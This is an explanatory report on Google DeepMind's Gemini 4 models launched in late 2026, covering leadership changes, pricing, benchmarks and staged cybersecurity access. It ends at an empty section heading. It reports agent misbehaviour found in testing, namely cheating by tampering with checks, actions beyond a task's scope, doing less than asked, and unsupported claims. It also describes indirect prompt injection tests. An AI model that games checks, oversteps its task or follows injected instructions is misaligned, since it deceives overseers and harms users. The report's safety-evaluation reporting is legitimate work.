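# The Gemini 4 models launched under Koray Kavukcuoglu, August–November 2026

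## The change of leadership and the four launches

Gemini is a line of general-purpose AI models built by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The models learn from large amounts of text, images, audio and computer code, and can answer questions, write software and carry out work on a computer. Google released the latest generation, Gemini 4, in October and November 2026 as four models named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Koray Kavukcuoglu had become head of the laboratory on 5 August. In an interview that the Financial Times published on 29 November, he credited much of the recent progress, and the faster pace of releases, to AI systems that help build their own successors.

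### The August reorganisation

Kavukcuoglu, a Turkish engineer, had spent 13 years at DeepMind when he took it over. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* repeats Sundar Pichai's account of those years. According to Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, Kavukcuoglu set up the lab's deep learning team and led the work on DQN and WaveNet. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and WaveNet generated speech one tiny sample of sound at a time. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Google DeepMind (2023) announced at the same time that Kavukcuoglu would lead a new scientific board to oversee the direction of research.

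In June 2025, Pichai promoted him again, to Google's chief AI architect, a new post with the rank of senior vice president, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). His job was to get the lab's models into Google's products faster. Reuters (2025) also reported that he would move from London to California and stay on as DeepMind's chief technology officer. He would report to Pichai as chief AI architect and to Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder and chief executive, as chief technology officer.

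The August change left Kavukcuoglu with one boss instead of two. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, told staff that Hassabis was giving up the daily running of the lab to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture", as quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026). He kept Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind as senior vice president and answers to Pichai, though Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, pointed out that he does not have a stand-alone chief executive's title. 9to5Google (2026) quotes Pichai as saying that Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and the tools for developers. Kavukcuoglu is also still chief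 AI architect. When he explains in public why the models have improved, he is therefore describing his own organisation's work.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee of 27 years, left on the same day as Hassabis's move to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, with Alphabet as a founding investor. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* identified Dean and Vinyals as Gemini's two technical co-leads, based on their online profiles. A Google spokesperson said that Dean's departure and Hassabis's move were unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). According to Nolan, Discovery Loop aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, an idea close to the one Kavukcuoglu would credit for Google's gains in November.

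In his August note to staff, Hassabis named Gemini 4 among the unreleased models on which the lab was making "great progress", Nolan reports, so work on it was under way before the handover. Kavukcuoglu contributed to it as chief technology officer, but the fact that the models launched after he took over does not show that the change of leadership produced them.

### From the handover to the interview

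| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | Kavukcuoglu takes charge of Google DeepMind |
| 30 September | Google announces Argon and gives it to a small group of cybersecurity defenders |
| 13 October | Google releases Argon to developers, companies and paying subscribers |
| 28 October | Google announces Carbon |
| 10 November | Google releases Carbon |
| 12 November | Google announces and releases Hydrogen |
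| 18 November | Google announces and releases Neon |
| 29 November | The Financial Times publishes its interview with Kavukcuoglu |

Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented the first of the four models on 30 September, eight weeks after taking over. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported that only trusted cybersecurity defenders had access while Google went through the US government's voluntary process for checking models before release. The defenders got the model through Google's Fairwind Program, and Google wanted early testers' feedback to adjust the guardrails, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and a Month of AI Breakthroughs* (2026). Kavukcuoglu announced the general release 13 days later in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On the same day, Google opened the model to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers, according to its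 post *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026).

Carbon also took 13 days from announcement to release. The two later models had no such gap. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Hydrogen on 12 November, and developers could start building with it immediately (Rojas, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks*). *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Neon six days later.

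Almost ten weeks passed between the handover and the first general release, and then three of the four models came out within nine days. The pace looks very fast measured from 13 October, but less so measured from 5 August or earlier. Mills put Argon nearly a year after Gemini 3, the previous flagship generation, and Google had missed a June date for a model in between. Four launches in five weeks also do not necessarily represent four separate research achievements, because developers commonly make several models of different sizes from much the same data, methods and software, and can choose when to release each one.

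The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* is a recording of an interview he gave on stage in San Francisco before his conversation with the Financial Times.

### What "four models" counts

Reports of the interview, such as Techkoll's Swedish-language *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026), tend to say that Google had released four Gemini models in a few months. Taken literally, that number is too low. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) more precisely reports four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November.

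Google kept releasing models from the older Gemini 3 generation during this period. A model card is a short public document on how a developer built and tested a model, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the date the lab published or last updated each one. The card for Gemini 3.7 Flash is dated 13 August, and the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash is dated 2 September. Flash is Google's name for its smaller, faster and cheaper models. Besides Argon, the list has seven Gemini entries dated between 5 August and 5 November, including speech models, an image model and a video model, though some of the dates may mark revisions of older products. In mid-October, Google's catalogue for developers listed one Gemini 4 model, Argon, and nineteen from the Gemini 3 generation. Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots, followed in November. The count of four launches also leaves out special versions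 for cybersecurity, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber in September and a variant of Neon that Google planned to give first to the Fairwind defenders.

The omissions matter because Kavukcuoglu's claim is partly about pace. The cards for the Flash models 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 are dated 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September, so the gaps between them shrank from nine weeks to about three. If those dates are close to the real launches, Google was already releasing its cheaper models faster by the time Argon appeared, and part of that increase came before the change of leadership. By contrast, after Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, Google released no larger general-purpose model until October.

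### What the names mean

The four models are named after chemical elements, but their ranking does not follow the periodic table. Neon is a heavier element than carbon, yet the Neon model ranks below Carbon. Google instead distinguishes the models by purpose. In *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, the Taiwanese reporter 羅 (2026) places Carbon first, for the hardest work, which needs long reasoning; Neon second, as a compromise between ability and cost; and Hydrogen third, for speed on everyday tasks. Argon, the oldest of the family, has no separate place in this order, but Rojas groups it with Carbon as one of the two more powerful models above Hydrogen.

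The prices of the two cheaper models follow the same order. Google charges by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word. Rojas gives Hydrogen's price as $1.50 per million tokens, and TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* lists Neon at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. According to Google's own figures in Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026), Neon finishes a task three times faster than Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost. A lower price is weak evidence that a model is smaller, meaning it has fewer internal parameters, because a company can also cut prices through better chips or thinner margins.

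### How developers build, price and test such models

A language model reads text as tokens and writes one token at a time. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, which is one million tokens for Argon and Neon. Current models also write out their reasoning before answering, and Google bills these "thinking" tokens as output. The cost of a job therefore depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token. Suppose Neon reads 200,000 tokens of a company's code and writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The input costs $0.60 and the output $0.30, for a total of $0.90. If the model needs twice as much output to solve the same problem, the total rises to $1.20 at the same token prices.

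Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the larger stage, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in vast amounts of data. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the errors. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and acts. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Improvements can come from either stage, and AI can help with both. A model might speed up the code for a pre-training run, or write and grade the practice problems for post-training. Developers can redo post-training on the same pre-trained model, so they can sometimes release a noticeably better version without repeating pre-training, the most expensive step.

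An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot repair mistakes, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.5% per step, the probability is about 61%. Real agents catch some of their errors, so these figures are only illustrative, but a modest gain in the underlying model can look like a large one on long tasks for the same reason.

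Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and instructions and limits how long it can keep trying. The same model can do well in one harness and poorly in another, so a comparison between two companies' models is reliable only if the tester ran both under similar conditions. On the day of Argon's announcement, Mills pointed out that developers can train a model to do well on benchmarks, and that the gains may not carry over to ordinary work.

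Kavukcuoglu attributes the gains to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. 羅 describes the help as writing code, designing experiments and analysing test results. In an older, more dramatic sense, the term means a machine rewriting itself faster and faster with no human involved, but the process can also be partial and directed by people at every step. At one end of the range, an engineer lets a model draft some of the training code. At the other end, agents would choose the research questions, run the experiments and decide what goes into the next model.

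Google DeepMind also has a Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, which commits it to testing its strongest models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. The framework's thresholds, called critical capability levels, describe abilities that could make a model a severe risk without added safeguards, such as enough hacking skill to give attackers substantial help. The lab looks for early signs that a model is nearing such a level, and its possible responses include tighter security against theft of the model's parameters and limits on release. Machine-learning research is one of the areas with a critical capability level, because a model that could do much of that work might speed up AI development beyond what people can safely manage.

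## Gemini 4 Argon

Google built Argon for what it calls "deep work", or complex, multi-step tasks in coding, finance, law, cybersecurity and science. One such task might be to read several years of a company's accounts, build a financial model from them and check the result. Deccan Chronicle's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon For Developers, Businesses* (2026) described the release as an attempt to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

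The clearest technical change in Argon is its higher output limit. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model can write about 1 million tokens in one response, up from 64,000 in earlier Gemini models. That is roughly 750,000 words, compared with 48,000. The limit also covers the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports Google's claim that Argon can think and write for hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single run. The higher limit doesn't guarantee that the model stays accurate for that long.

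### Access and the Fairwind Program

Cybersecurity defenders got Argon first, through the four-week-old Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the program on 2 September as a way to give governments and trusted partners limited access to Google's cyber defence tools. Members started with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a smaller model for security work, and CodeMender, according to GadgetBond's *What is Google’s Fairwind Program?* (2026). CodeMender is a Google tool with separate commands for finding, verifying and fixing a flaw in a program. By the end of September, more than 650 organisations had joined, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, Riley reports.

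The case for giving defenders a head start is that attackers and defenders need much the same skills. An agent that finds an unknown security flaw in a hospital's software can help the supplier fix it or help a criminal steal patients' records. If defenders get the agent first, they can find and patch some flaws before attackers have anything comparable.

Fairwind members and Google's own teams also got a version of Argon without the cyber guardrails, which block requests that could help an attacker. Defenders often have good reason to make such requests. For example, a security tester may need code that exploits a flaw to prove that the flaw is real. Kovacs (2026) reported the same arrangement in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. The arrangement's safety depends on how well Google vets the members and whether hundreds of organisations keep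 their accounts secure.

Google had planned to start the wider release with paying developers and subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, according to Zorz. On 13 October it went further and included the cheaper AI Pro plan. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) lists what each group received:

| Group | Access from 13 October |
|---|---|
| Developers and companies | Argon through Google's API, the interface by which other software calls the model |
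| AI Ultra subscribers | The Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and Antigravity, Google's tool for writing software with agents |
| AI Pro subscribers | The Gemini app and AI Mode |
| Scientists | 10,000 free places on Antigravity's highest usage tier for six months, by application |
| Cybersecurity defenders | Fairwind places for hundreds more partners |

Google promised consumers better writing, with fewer clichés, less repetition and more direct answers (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*). At the same time, the Gemini app gained connections to more than 40 other apps.

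Google plans to send all developers' requests for Argon to its successor, Carbon, from 15 December, according to a copy of Google's notices in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. That is nine weeks after Argon's general release.

### Specifications and price

Argon takes in text, images, video and audio, and produces text. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list a limit of 1,048,576 tokens (2^20) for both input and output. Developers can choose a low, medium or high thinking level, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. More reasoning tends to help on hard problems, but it takes longer and costs more. Developers who choose the low level to save money probably won't get the scores that a model reaches at the high level.

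Until 30 November, Argon cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Both prices doubled on 1 December. Cached input is text that a developer sends repeatedly, such as a long manual or a codebase, and that Google keeps ready so the model doesn't have to reprocess it each time. It costs 95% less than ordinary input.

| | To 30 November 2026 | From 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
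| Input, per million tokens | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Output, per million tokens | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| Job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| The same job with all its input cached | $0.22 | $0.44 |

At the introductory prices, reading in the example job cost 200,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.40 and writing cost 20,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.20, for a total of $0.60. At the December prices, the two parts cost $0.80 and $0.40, or $1.20 in total. The same job costs $0.90 on Neon, so Argon was cheaper during the introductory period and is now a third more expensive. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous large model, the job costs $0.64 at Google Cloud's list prices. Argon's introductory price was close to that, and its full price is nearly double.

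Google Cloud gave the discount as credits worth half of what a customer spent, and excluded Argon Cyber Permissive, a separately listed version for security work. Customers who can wait pay half the standard rate, and those who want priority pay 80% more than the standard rate.

Since 13 November, Google has charged for the retrievable part of any response longer than 32,000 tokens, even if the connection times out and the request fails. At full price, the output alone of a maximum-length answer would cost about $21. The move to Carbon could also raise bills, even though its token prices are the same, because it can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, according to Releasebot.

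### Google's demonstrations

Most of Google's examples come from its own engineers and scientists. The largest software example involves Chromium, the roughly 40 million lines of open-source code behind the Chrome browser. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model*, the Chrome team used Argon to separate the core code for handling web pages from a legacy folder of roughly 6 million lines. Refactoring, or reorganising a program without changing what it does, is hard in old code because thousands of other parts may depend on the piece being moved, and engineers must find and redirect each of those links. Google expects the new structure to let a live page move between tabs, side panels and floating windows without reloading, and to remove one category of crashes.

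Google says the team finished months of work in weeks. Google presumably estimated the months, since measuring them would have required a second team to do the same job without Argon. The folder contains 6 million lines, but the team may have changed far fewer.

A smaller project on libgav1, Google's open-source video decoder, gives a clearer comparison. Argon agents began with an existing version in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Riley reports that they rewrote 32,000 lines of the code that most affects speed, and that the decoder now runs 2.7 times faster than the earlier Rust version with identical video output. This comparison does not include the original decoder, which may have been faster.

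Other agents are converting more than 800,000 lines of Zircon, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, into Rust. That work is less advanced. Zorz reported on 1 October that such rewrites still had to pass audits, testing and review before Google could use them. Engineers also used Argon agents to search for wasted memory across Google's data centres, which freed more than 300 tebibytes.

Argon made the chemistry package xTB 2.3 times faster. Chemists use xTB to estimate the shapes and energies of molecules, often in large numbers, with an approximate form of quantum mechanics. Google also reported a 2.85-fold speed-up in running Gemma 4 E2B, one of its small open models, and nearly twice the throughput for an internal version of AlphaQubit, its AI system for correcting errors in quantum computers. Speed-ups suit AI agents because an agent can time each attempt, check that the results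 still match and try again. They are weaker evidence of how well Argon would do work that can't be scored as quickly.

Google's scientists used Argon to design serine esterases, enzymes that use the amino acid serine to break a common type of chemical bond. Laboratory tests confirmed that five of the designs sped up the reaction. This is better evidence than a simulation would be, because a design that looks right on a computer can do nothing in a test tube. But *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* does not give the number of designs that failed or compare the five with natural enzymes. Five successes would be much more impressive from six attempts than from several hundred.

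A Google team and the physicist Matt Landreman used Argon to find a broader class of counterexamples to Grad's conjecture, roughly the claim that a smooth equilibrium of hot plasma in a magnetic field must be symmetrical. Researchers can use the counterexamples to test programs that simulate stellarators, fusion devices with a twisted, asymmetrical shape. Gamow Labs researchers also used Argon to find a chromosomal rearrangement that routine software had missed for years. People worked with the model in both cases, so neither result shows what Argon could have done alone.

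The security examples are harder for outsiders to check. Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, used Argon in Scan for Good, which looks for dangerous weaknesses in critical public infrastructure and fixes them for free. Google says Argon found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed, which exposed sensitive personal information in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Zorz noted that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. By mid-October Wiz had also used Argon to fix a flaw in a file-download system that exposed a master key and gave administrator access.

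Evidence on finance and law comes mainly from customer comments that Google DeepMind chose for its product page. Box, a document-management company, measured a 14% improvement in accuracy over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kepler, a financial-analysis company, found that Gemini 4 matched its analysts' reference models on more than 99% of figures. At 99%, a financial model with 1,000 figures could still contain ten wrong ones, and one wrong figure can change a valuation. In one legal evaluation, Argon found a relevant detail missing from the human expert's answer key.

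Google also tested Argon internally on a robot. The model processed a video of a person playing cornhole, a game in which players throw bean bags at a hole in a board, and wrote code to simulate the game. Google transferred the skill to Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo, which then sank seven shots in a row. That is unlikely to be luck, but the success rate can't be calculated without the total number of throws.

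### Task scores and where rivals led

On the day of the announcement, Google's charts made Argon look like the strongest model available. It scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software-engineering tasks, against 74.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its lead was larger on AutomationBench, a test of start-to-finish business tasks made by the software company Zapier, where it scored 51.3% against 42.5% for Opus 5.5. Riley cites a VentureBeat count in which Argon came first outright on 12 of the charts' 18 benchmarks.

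A later table that Google DeepMind published to present Carbon shows more mixed results. It also includes Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model.

| Benchmark | Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE 2 | 55.0% | **65.5%** | 62.3% | 56.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 69.0% | **73.1%** | 71.6% | no score |
| OSWorld-2.1 (offline subset) | 74.7% | 80.9% | **87.2%** | 76.8% |
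| RiemannBench | **76.0%** | 72.0% | 69.6% | 65.6% |
| GraphWalks (256,000 to 1 million tokens) | **84.2%** | 71.8% | 66.8% | 65.0% |

Argon came last of the four on FrontierSWE 2, which tests agents on demanding software-engineering tasks, and scored more than ten points below Astra. It came first on DeepSWE, which also tests long programming tasks, so rankings depend a good deal on which tasks a benchmark contains.

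Agents' Last Exam covers professional work at a computer. Google lists it under computer use in Argon's table and under knowledge work in the tables for Hydrogen and Neon. Argon trailed Astra and Opus 5.5 by only a few points.

The widest gap was on OSWorld, which gives an agent a virtual computer and an instruction, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. The agent looks at the screen, moves the mouse and types, and a program checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. The offline subset presumably leaves out tasks that need the live internet, where changes to websites make scores hard to compare. Argon missed about a quarter of the available marks, twice the share that Opus 5.5 missed.

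RiemannBench consists of very hard mathematics problems. Argon scored 76.0%, ahead of all three rivals and even Carbon, which scored 72.0%. But the test appears to be small, so a four-point gap could easily be chance. Every RiemannBench score that Google published is a multiple of 0.8 percentage points, which would result from 25 problems with five attempts at each, or from 125 problems with one attempt.

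Argon's lead on GraphWalks is much larger. OpenAI introduced this benchmark in 2025 to test whether a model can use information scattered through a very long text. The text lists connections between points in a network, and the model has to do a breadth-first search. It starts at one point, finds every point directly connected to it, then every point connected to those, and so on to a set distance. Searching for a single phrase doesn't help, because each step depends on the previous result. In the version Google reports, the text is 256,000 to 1 million tokens long.

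GraphWalks uses the F1 score, which penalises both wrong answers and missing ones. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's answers that are correct and R is the share of the correct answers that it found. If a model lists eight of the ten correct points and no wrong ones, P is 1, R is 0.8 and F1 is about 0.89. Argon scored 84.2%, more than 12 percentage points above Astra, which fits Google's emphasis on long tasks. However, the networks are artificial, and working with a contract or a large program also requires judgement about what matters.

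The same table lists Argon's scores on 14 tests of particular tasks. Argon beat every listed rival on five, tied with Astra for first on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security flaws, and trailed at least one rival on the other eight. In one of those eight, Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and is scored on its final bank balance. Argon ended with $13,718 and Astra with $15,515. Astra and Opus 5.5 were also the main rivals in the September charts, where Argon had led on two-thirds of the tests, so new competitors explain little of the difference. Google chose different benchmarks for Carbon's launch, and Argon, its six-week-old flagship, no longer came out ahead on them.

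## Gemini 4 Carbon

Carbon does the same kinds of work as Argon, but Google built it to be better at cybersecurity and to work longer without supervision. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's strongest model. A typical job might be tracing an intermittent crash in a large program. Carbon has to reproduce the crash, guess the cause, test the guess, drop it if it is wrong, and write a fix that doesn't break anything else.

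Google wrote that its teams had seen Carbon "run for days" on bugs in large codebases and continue after failed attempts (reported in Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such long runs produce a working fix.

Carbon's results come partly from using more tokens than Argon to explore a problem and check its own work. Checking is especially useful on long tasks, where small errors compound.

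### The staged release

On 28 October, Google began giving a selected group of cyber defenders access to Carbon and planned to add more partners through the Fairwind Program. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon* that Google described the rollout as deliberately cautious. The company was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of new models and wanted to keep adjusting its safeguards before a wide release. Fairwind applicants go through a background check, and members must log their use and keep access within their own security teams. Google promised everyone else access "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

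Google released Carbon more widely on 10 November. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the only consumers to get it were AI Ultra subscribers, who could use it in the Gemini app, AI Mode in Search and Antigravity. Google gave no timeline for adding Carbon to the cheaper AI Pro plan, which includes Argon. Ultra costs $99.99 or $199.99 a month in the US, depending on the usage limits, according to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026). Fairwind members still have a separate cybersecurity version with fewer guardrails.

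Google also previewed /swarm, an Antigravity feature that splits one request among several agents. Carbon can handle the overall design while faster models build the parts.

### Specifications, price and cost

Google's October announcement gave no context window for Carbon. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* lists a context window of 1 million tokens, with text, images, speech and video as input and text as output. TrustList repeats these specifications, which match Argon's, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

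Carbon's token prices match Argon's, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until 30 November, and $4 and $20 since then. Franzen's comparison implies standard rates of $8 and $40 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was released the day before Carbon's general release.

A low token price doesn't necessarily make a job cheap. In *Two Hours of Carbon*, the developer paddo (2026) tested four models on six changes that programmers had already made to a commercial codebase. For each change, paddo restored the code to its earlier state, asked the model to make the change, and graded the result with the tests written for the original fix. Each model had 20 runs at medium effort.

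| | Carbon | Argon | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed every test | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Output tokens | 1.82 million | 1.37 million | 0.45 million | 0.49 million |
| Total cost at November prices | $60.38 | $57.68 | $60.14 | $38.45 |

Carbon wrote a third more tokens than Argon and had one more successful run, a result paddo called a tie. The two models also ran in different harnesses. Carbon's tokens cost a quarter as much as Fable 5.2's, but it wrote four times as many, so the total costs were almost equal. At December prices, the same Carbon runs would cost about $121, twice the Fable total.

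Carbon was also slow, averaging 30 minutes per fix. Four agents working at once used up the allowance on the $99.99 plan in about two hours. The allowance would probably have lasted longer with one agent at a time, but the limit makes it harder for subscribers to use Carbon for the long, parallel jobs that Google promotes.

Keverenge reports that Google still recommended Argon for most coding and knowledge work at the November release. However, Google plans to redirect developers' Argon requests to Carbon from 15 December.

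### Carbon against Argon, test by test

Google DeepMind published scores for both models on 14 tests of particular tasks, and Carbon did better on 13. Bold marks the best score in each row of the table.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Carbon | Argon | Change | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE 2 | Coding | 61.2% | 55.0% | +6.2 | **65.5%** | 62.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | **65.2%** | 57.1% | +8.1 | 59.1% | 59.6% |
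| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Professional computer work | **77.4%** | 69.0% | +8.4 | 73.1% | 71.6% |
| OSWorld-2.1 (offline subset) | Computer use | 81.5% | 74.7% | +6.8 | 80.9% | **87.2%** |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks | **53.9%** | 51.3% | +2.6 | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Running a simulated business | **$16,484** | $13,718 | +$2,766 | $15,515 | $9,235 |
| Chartography | Understanding images | **72.5%** | 71.6% | +0.9 | 71.0% | 66.3% |
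| Blueprint-Bench 2 | Understanding images | **58.6%** | 54.4% | +4.2 | 49.7% | 51.2% |
| GraphWalks (256,000 to 1 million tokens) | Long texts | **96.2%** | 84.2% | +12.0 | 71.8% | 66.8% |
| RiemannBench | Mathematics | 72.0% | **76.0%** | −4.0 | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Science | **64.8%** | 52.9% | +11.9 | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| CWE-bench | Fixing security flaws | **71.0%** | 68.0% | +3.0 | 68.0% | 67.0% |
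| ExploitGym | Checking whether flaws are exploitable | **54.8%** | 42.0% | +12.8 | 42.4% | 34.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Finding security flaws | **88.2%** | 83.4% | +4.8 | 85.4% | no score |

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line jobs, such as repairing a program or setting up a server. Carbon scored about eight points higher than Argon there and overtook Astra and Opus 5.5, which had both beaten Argon. The same thing happened on Agents' Last Exam. These gains are large enough to matter, but Carbon also uses more tokens, so its higher scores may come from a better model, more work on each problem, or both.

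Argon was already well ahead of its rivals on GraphWalks, scoring 15.8 points short of perfect. Carbon was 3.8 points short, which leaves the next model little room to improve on this test.

Some gains were much smaller. Carbon added less than a point on Chartography, and its 2.6-point gain on AutomationBench only extended a lead that Argon already had.

RiemannBench is the only test on which Carbon did worse than Argon. The test is so small that the drop probably amounts to about five answers and could be due to chance, but the result is no evidence that Carbon's extra computation helped with the hardest problems.

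Models from other companies beat Carbon on two of the tests. Opus 5.5 led OSWorld-2.1 by 5.7 points, although Carbon's deficit was less than half of Argon's. Astra led FrontierSWE 2 by 4.3 points, and Opus 5.5 also finished ahead of Carbon. That result counts against Carbon in software engineering, one of the main uses Google promotes it for.

Carbon came first on SWE-sweep, another coding test, but this means very little because it scored 9.6% to Astra's 9.5% and Google's table has no score for Argon. Carbon also beat Fable 5.1 on every test with a score for both in Google's table, but Fable 5.2 was already on sale when most customers got Carbon.

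On WebDev Arena, visitors compare web pages built by two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site turns their choices into Elo ratings. Carbon's rating rose by 89 points to 1,769, which put it fourth, according to HelenTech's *Google、新 AI モデル「Gemini 4 Carbon」を発表。現在は一部のサイバー防御担当者向け* (2026). Assuming the rise is measured from Argon, the Elo formula predicts that visitors would prefer Carbon's page to Argon's about 62% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−89/400))).

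### The cybersecurity results

Carbon came first on all three security benchmarks, which roughly follow the steps of a defender's job: finding flaws in real software (SEC-bench Pro), determining whether an attacker could use a flaw (ExploitGym), and repairing one (CWE-bench).

Carbon's biggest gain over Argon was 12.8 points on ExploitGym, compared with 3.0 points on CWE-bench. Points on different tests aren't directly comparable, but the pattern supports Google's caution. Knowing which flaws are exploitable helps defenders fix the most dangerous ones first, but it also helps attackers choose targets.

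Google ran these tests without the guardrails that ordinary customers get (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing*). The scores therefore measure the model's underlying ability rather than what the public can use.

Google also reported that, in internal results, Carbon produced secure code more than twice as often as Argon, and that the Chrome team found it more than ten times better at writing high-quality fixes than another lab's large model. Such a multiple can be misleading when the starting rate is low. For example, a model that succeeds 20% of the time is ten times better than one that succeeds 2% of the time, but it still usually fails.

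Carbon also resisted every attack in the security company Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for an agent to read and follow. On Argon, 0.7% of attacks worked. Carbon could still be vulnerable. If Gray Swan had tried 1,000 attacks without success, for example, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and real attackers can invent methods that the test doesn't include. Cornelißen advises developers to keep their other protections.

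### Behaviour on unsupervised work

An agent that works alone for hours can do damage by inventing facts, cheating or going beyond its instructions. Google reported improvements on all of these, according to Pogorelec:

- Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests.
- On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it tried to cheat in 0.4% of cases and never succeeded. Cheating means passing by a forbidden route, such as tampering with the checks.
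- Alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with instructions fell by almost 80% during coding work with Google's teams.
- Actions beyond the scope of the task fell by 26%, and what Google calls "under-service", presumably doing less than the user asked, fell by 29%.

A 26% reduction could be a fall from 10% of tasks to 7.4%, or from 1% to 0.74%, and users would notice these very differently. The drop in alerts is encouraging only if Google's monitoring detects Carbon's mistakes as reliably as it detected Argon's. The halving of unsupported claims did not hold in every setting. Carbon hallucinated at a higher rate than Argon in an independent test of factual knowledge, Franzen reports.

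Google does not appear to have said what feedback on Argon, if any, led to these changes, though the list reads like a response to complaints about that model. It did say that it wanted feedback on Carbon from defenders so that it could refine the guardrails.

### How Google made Carbon

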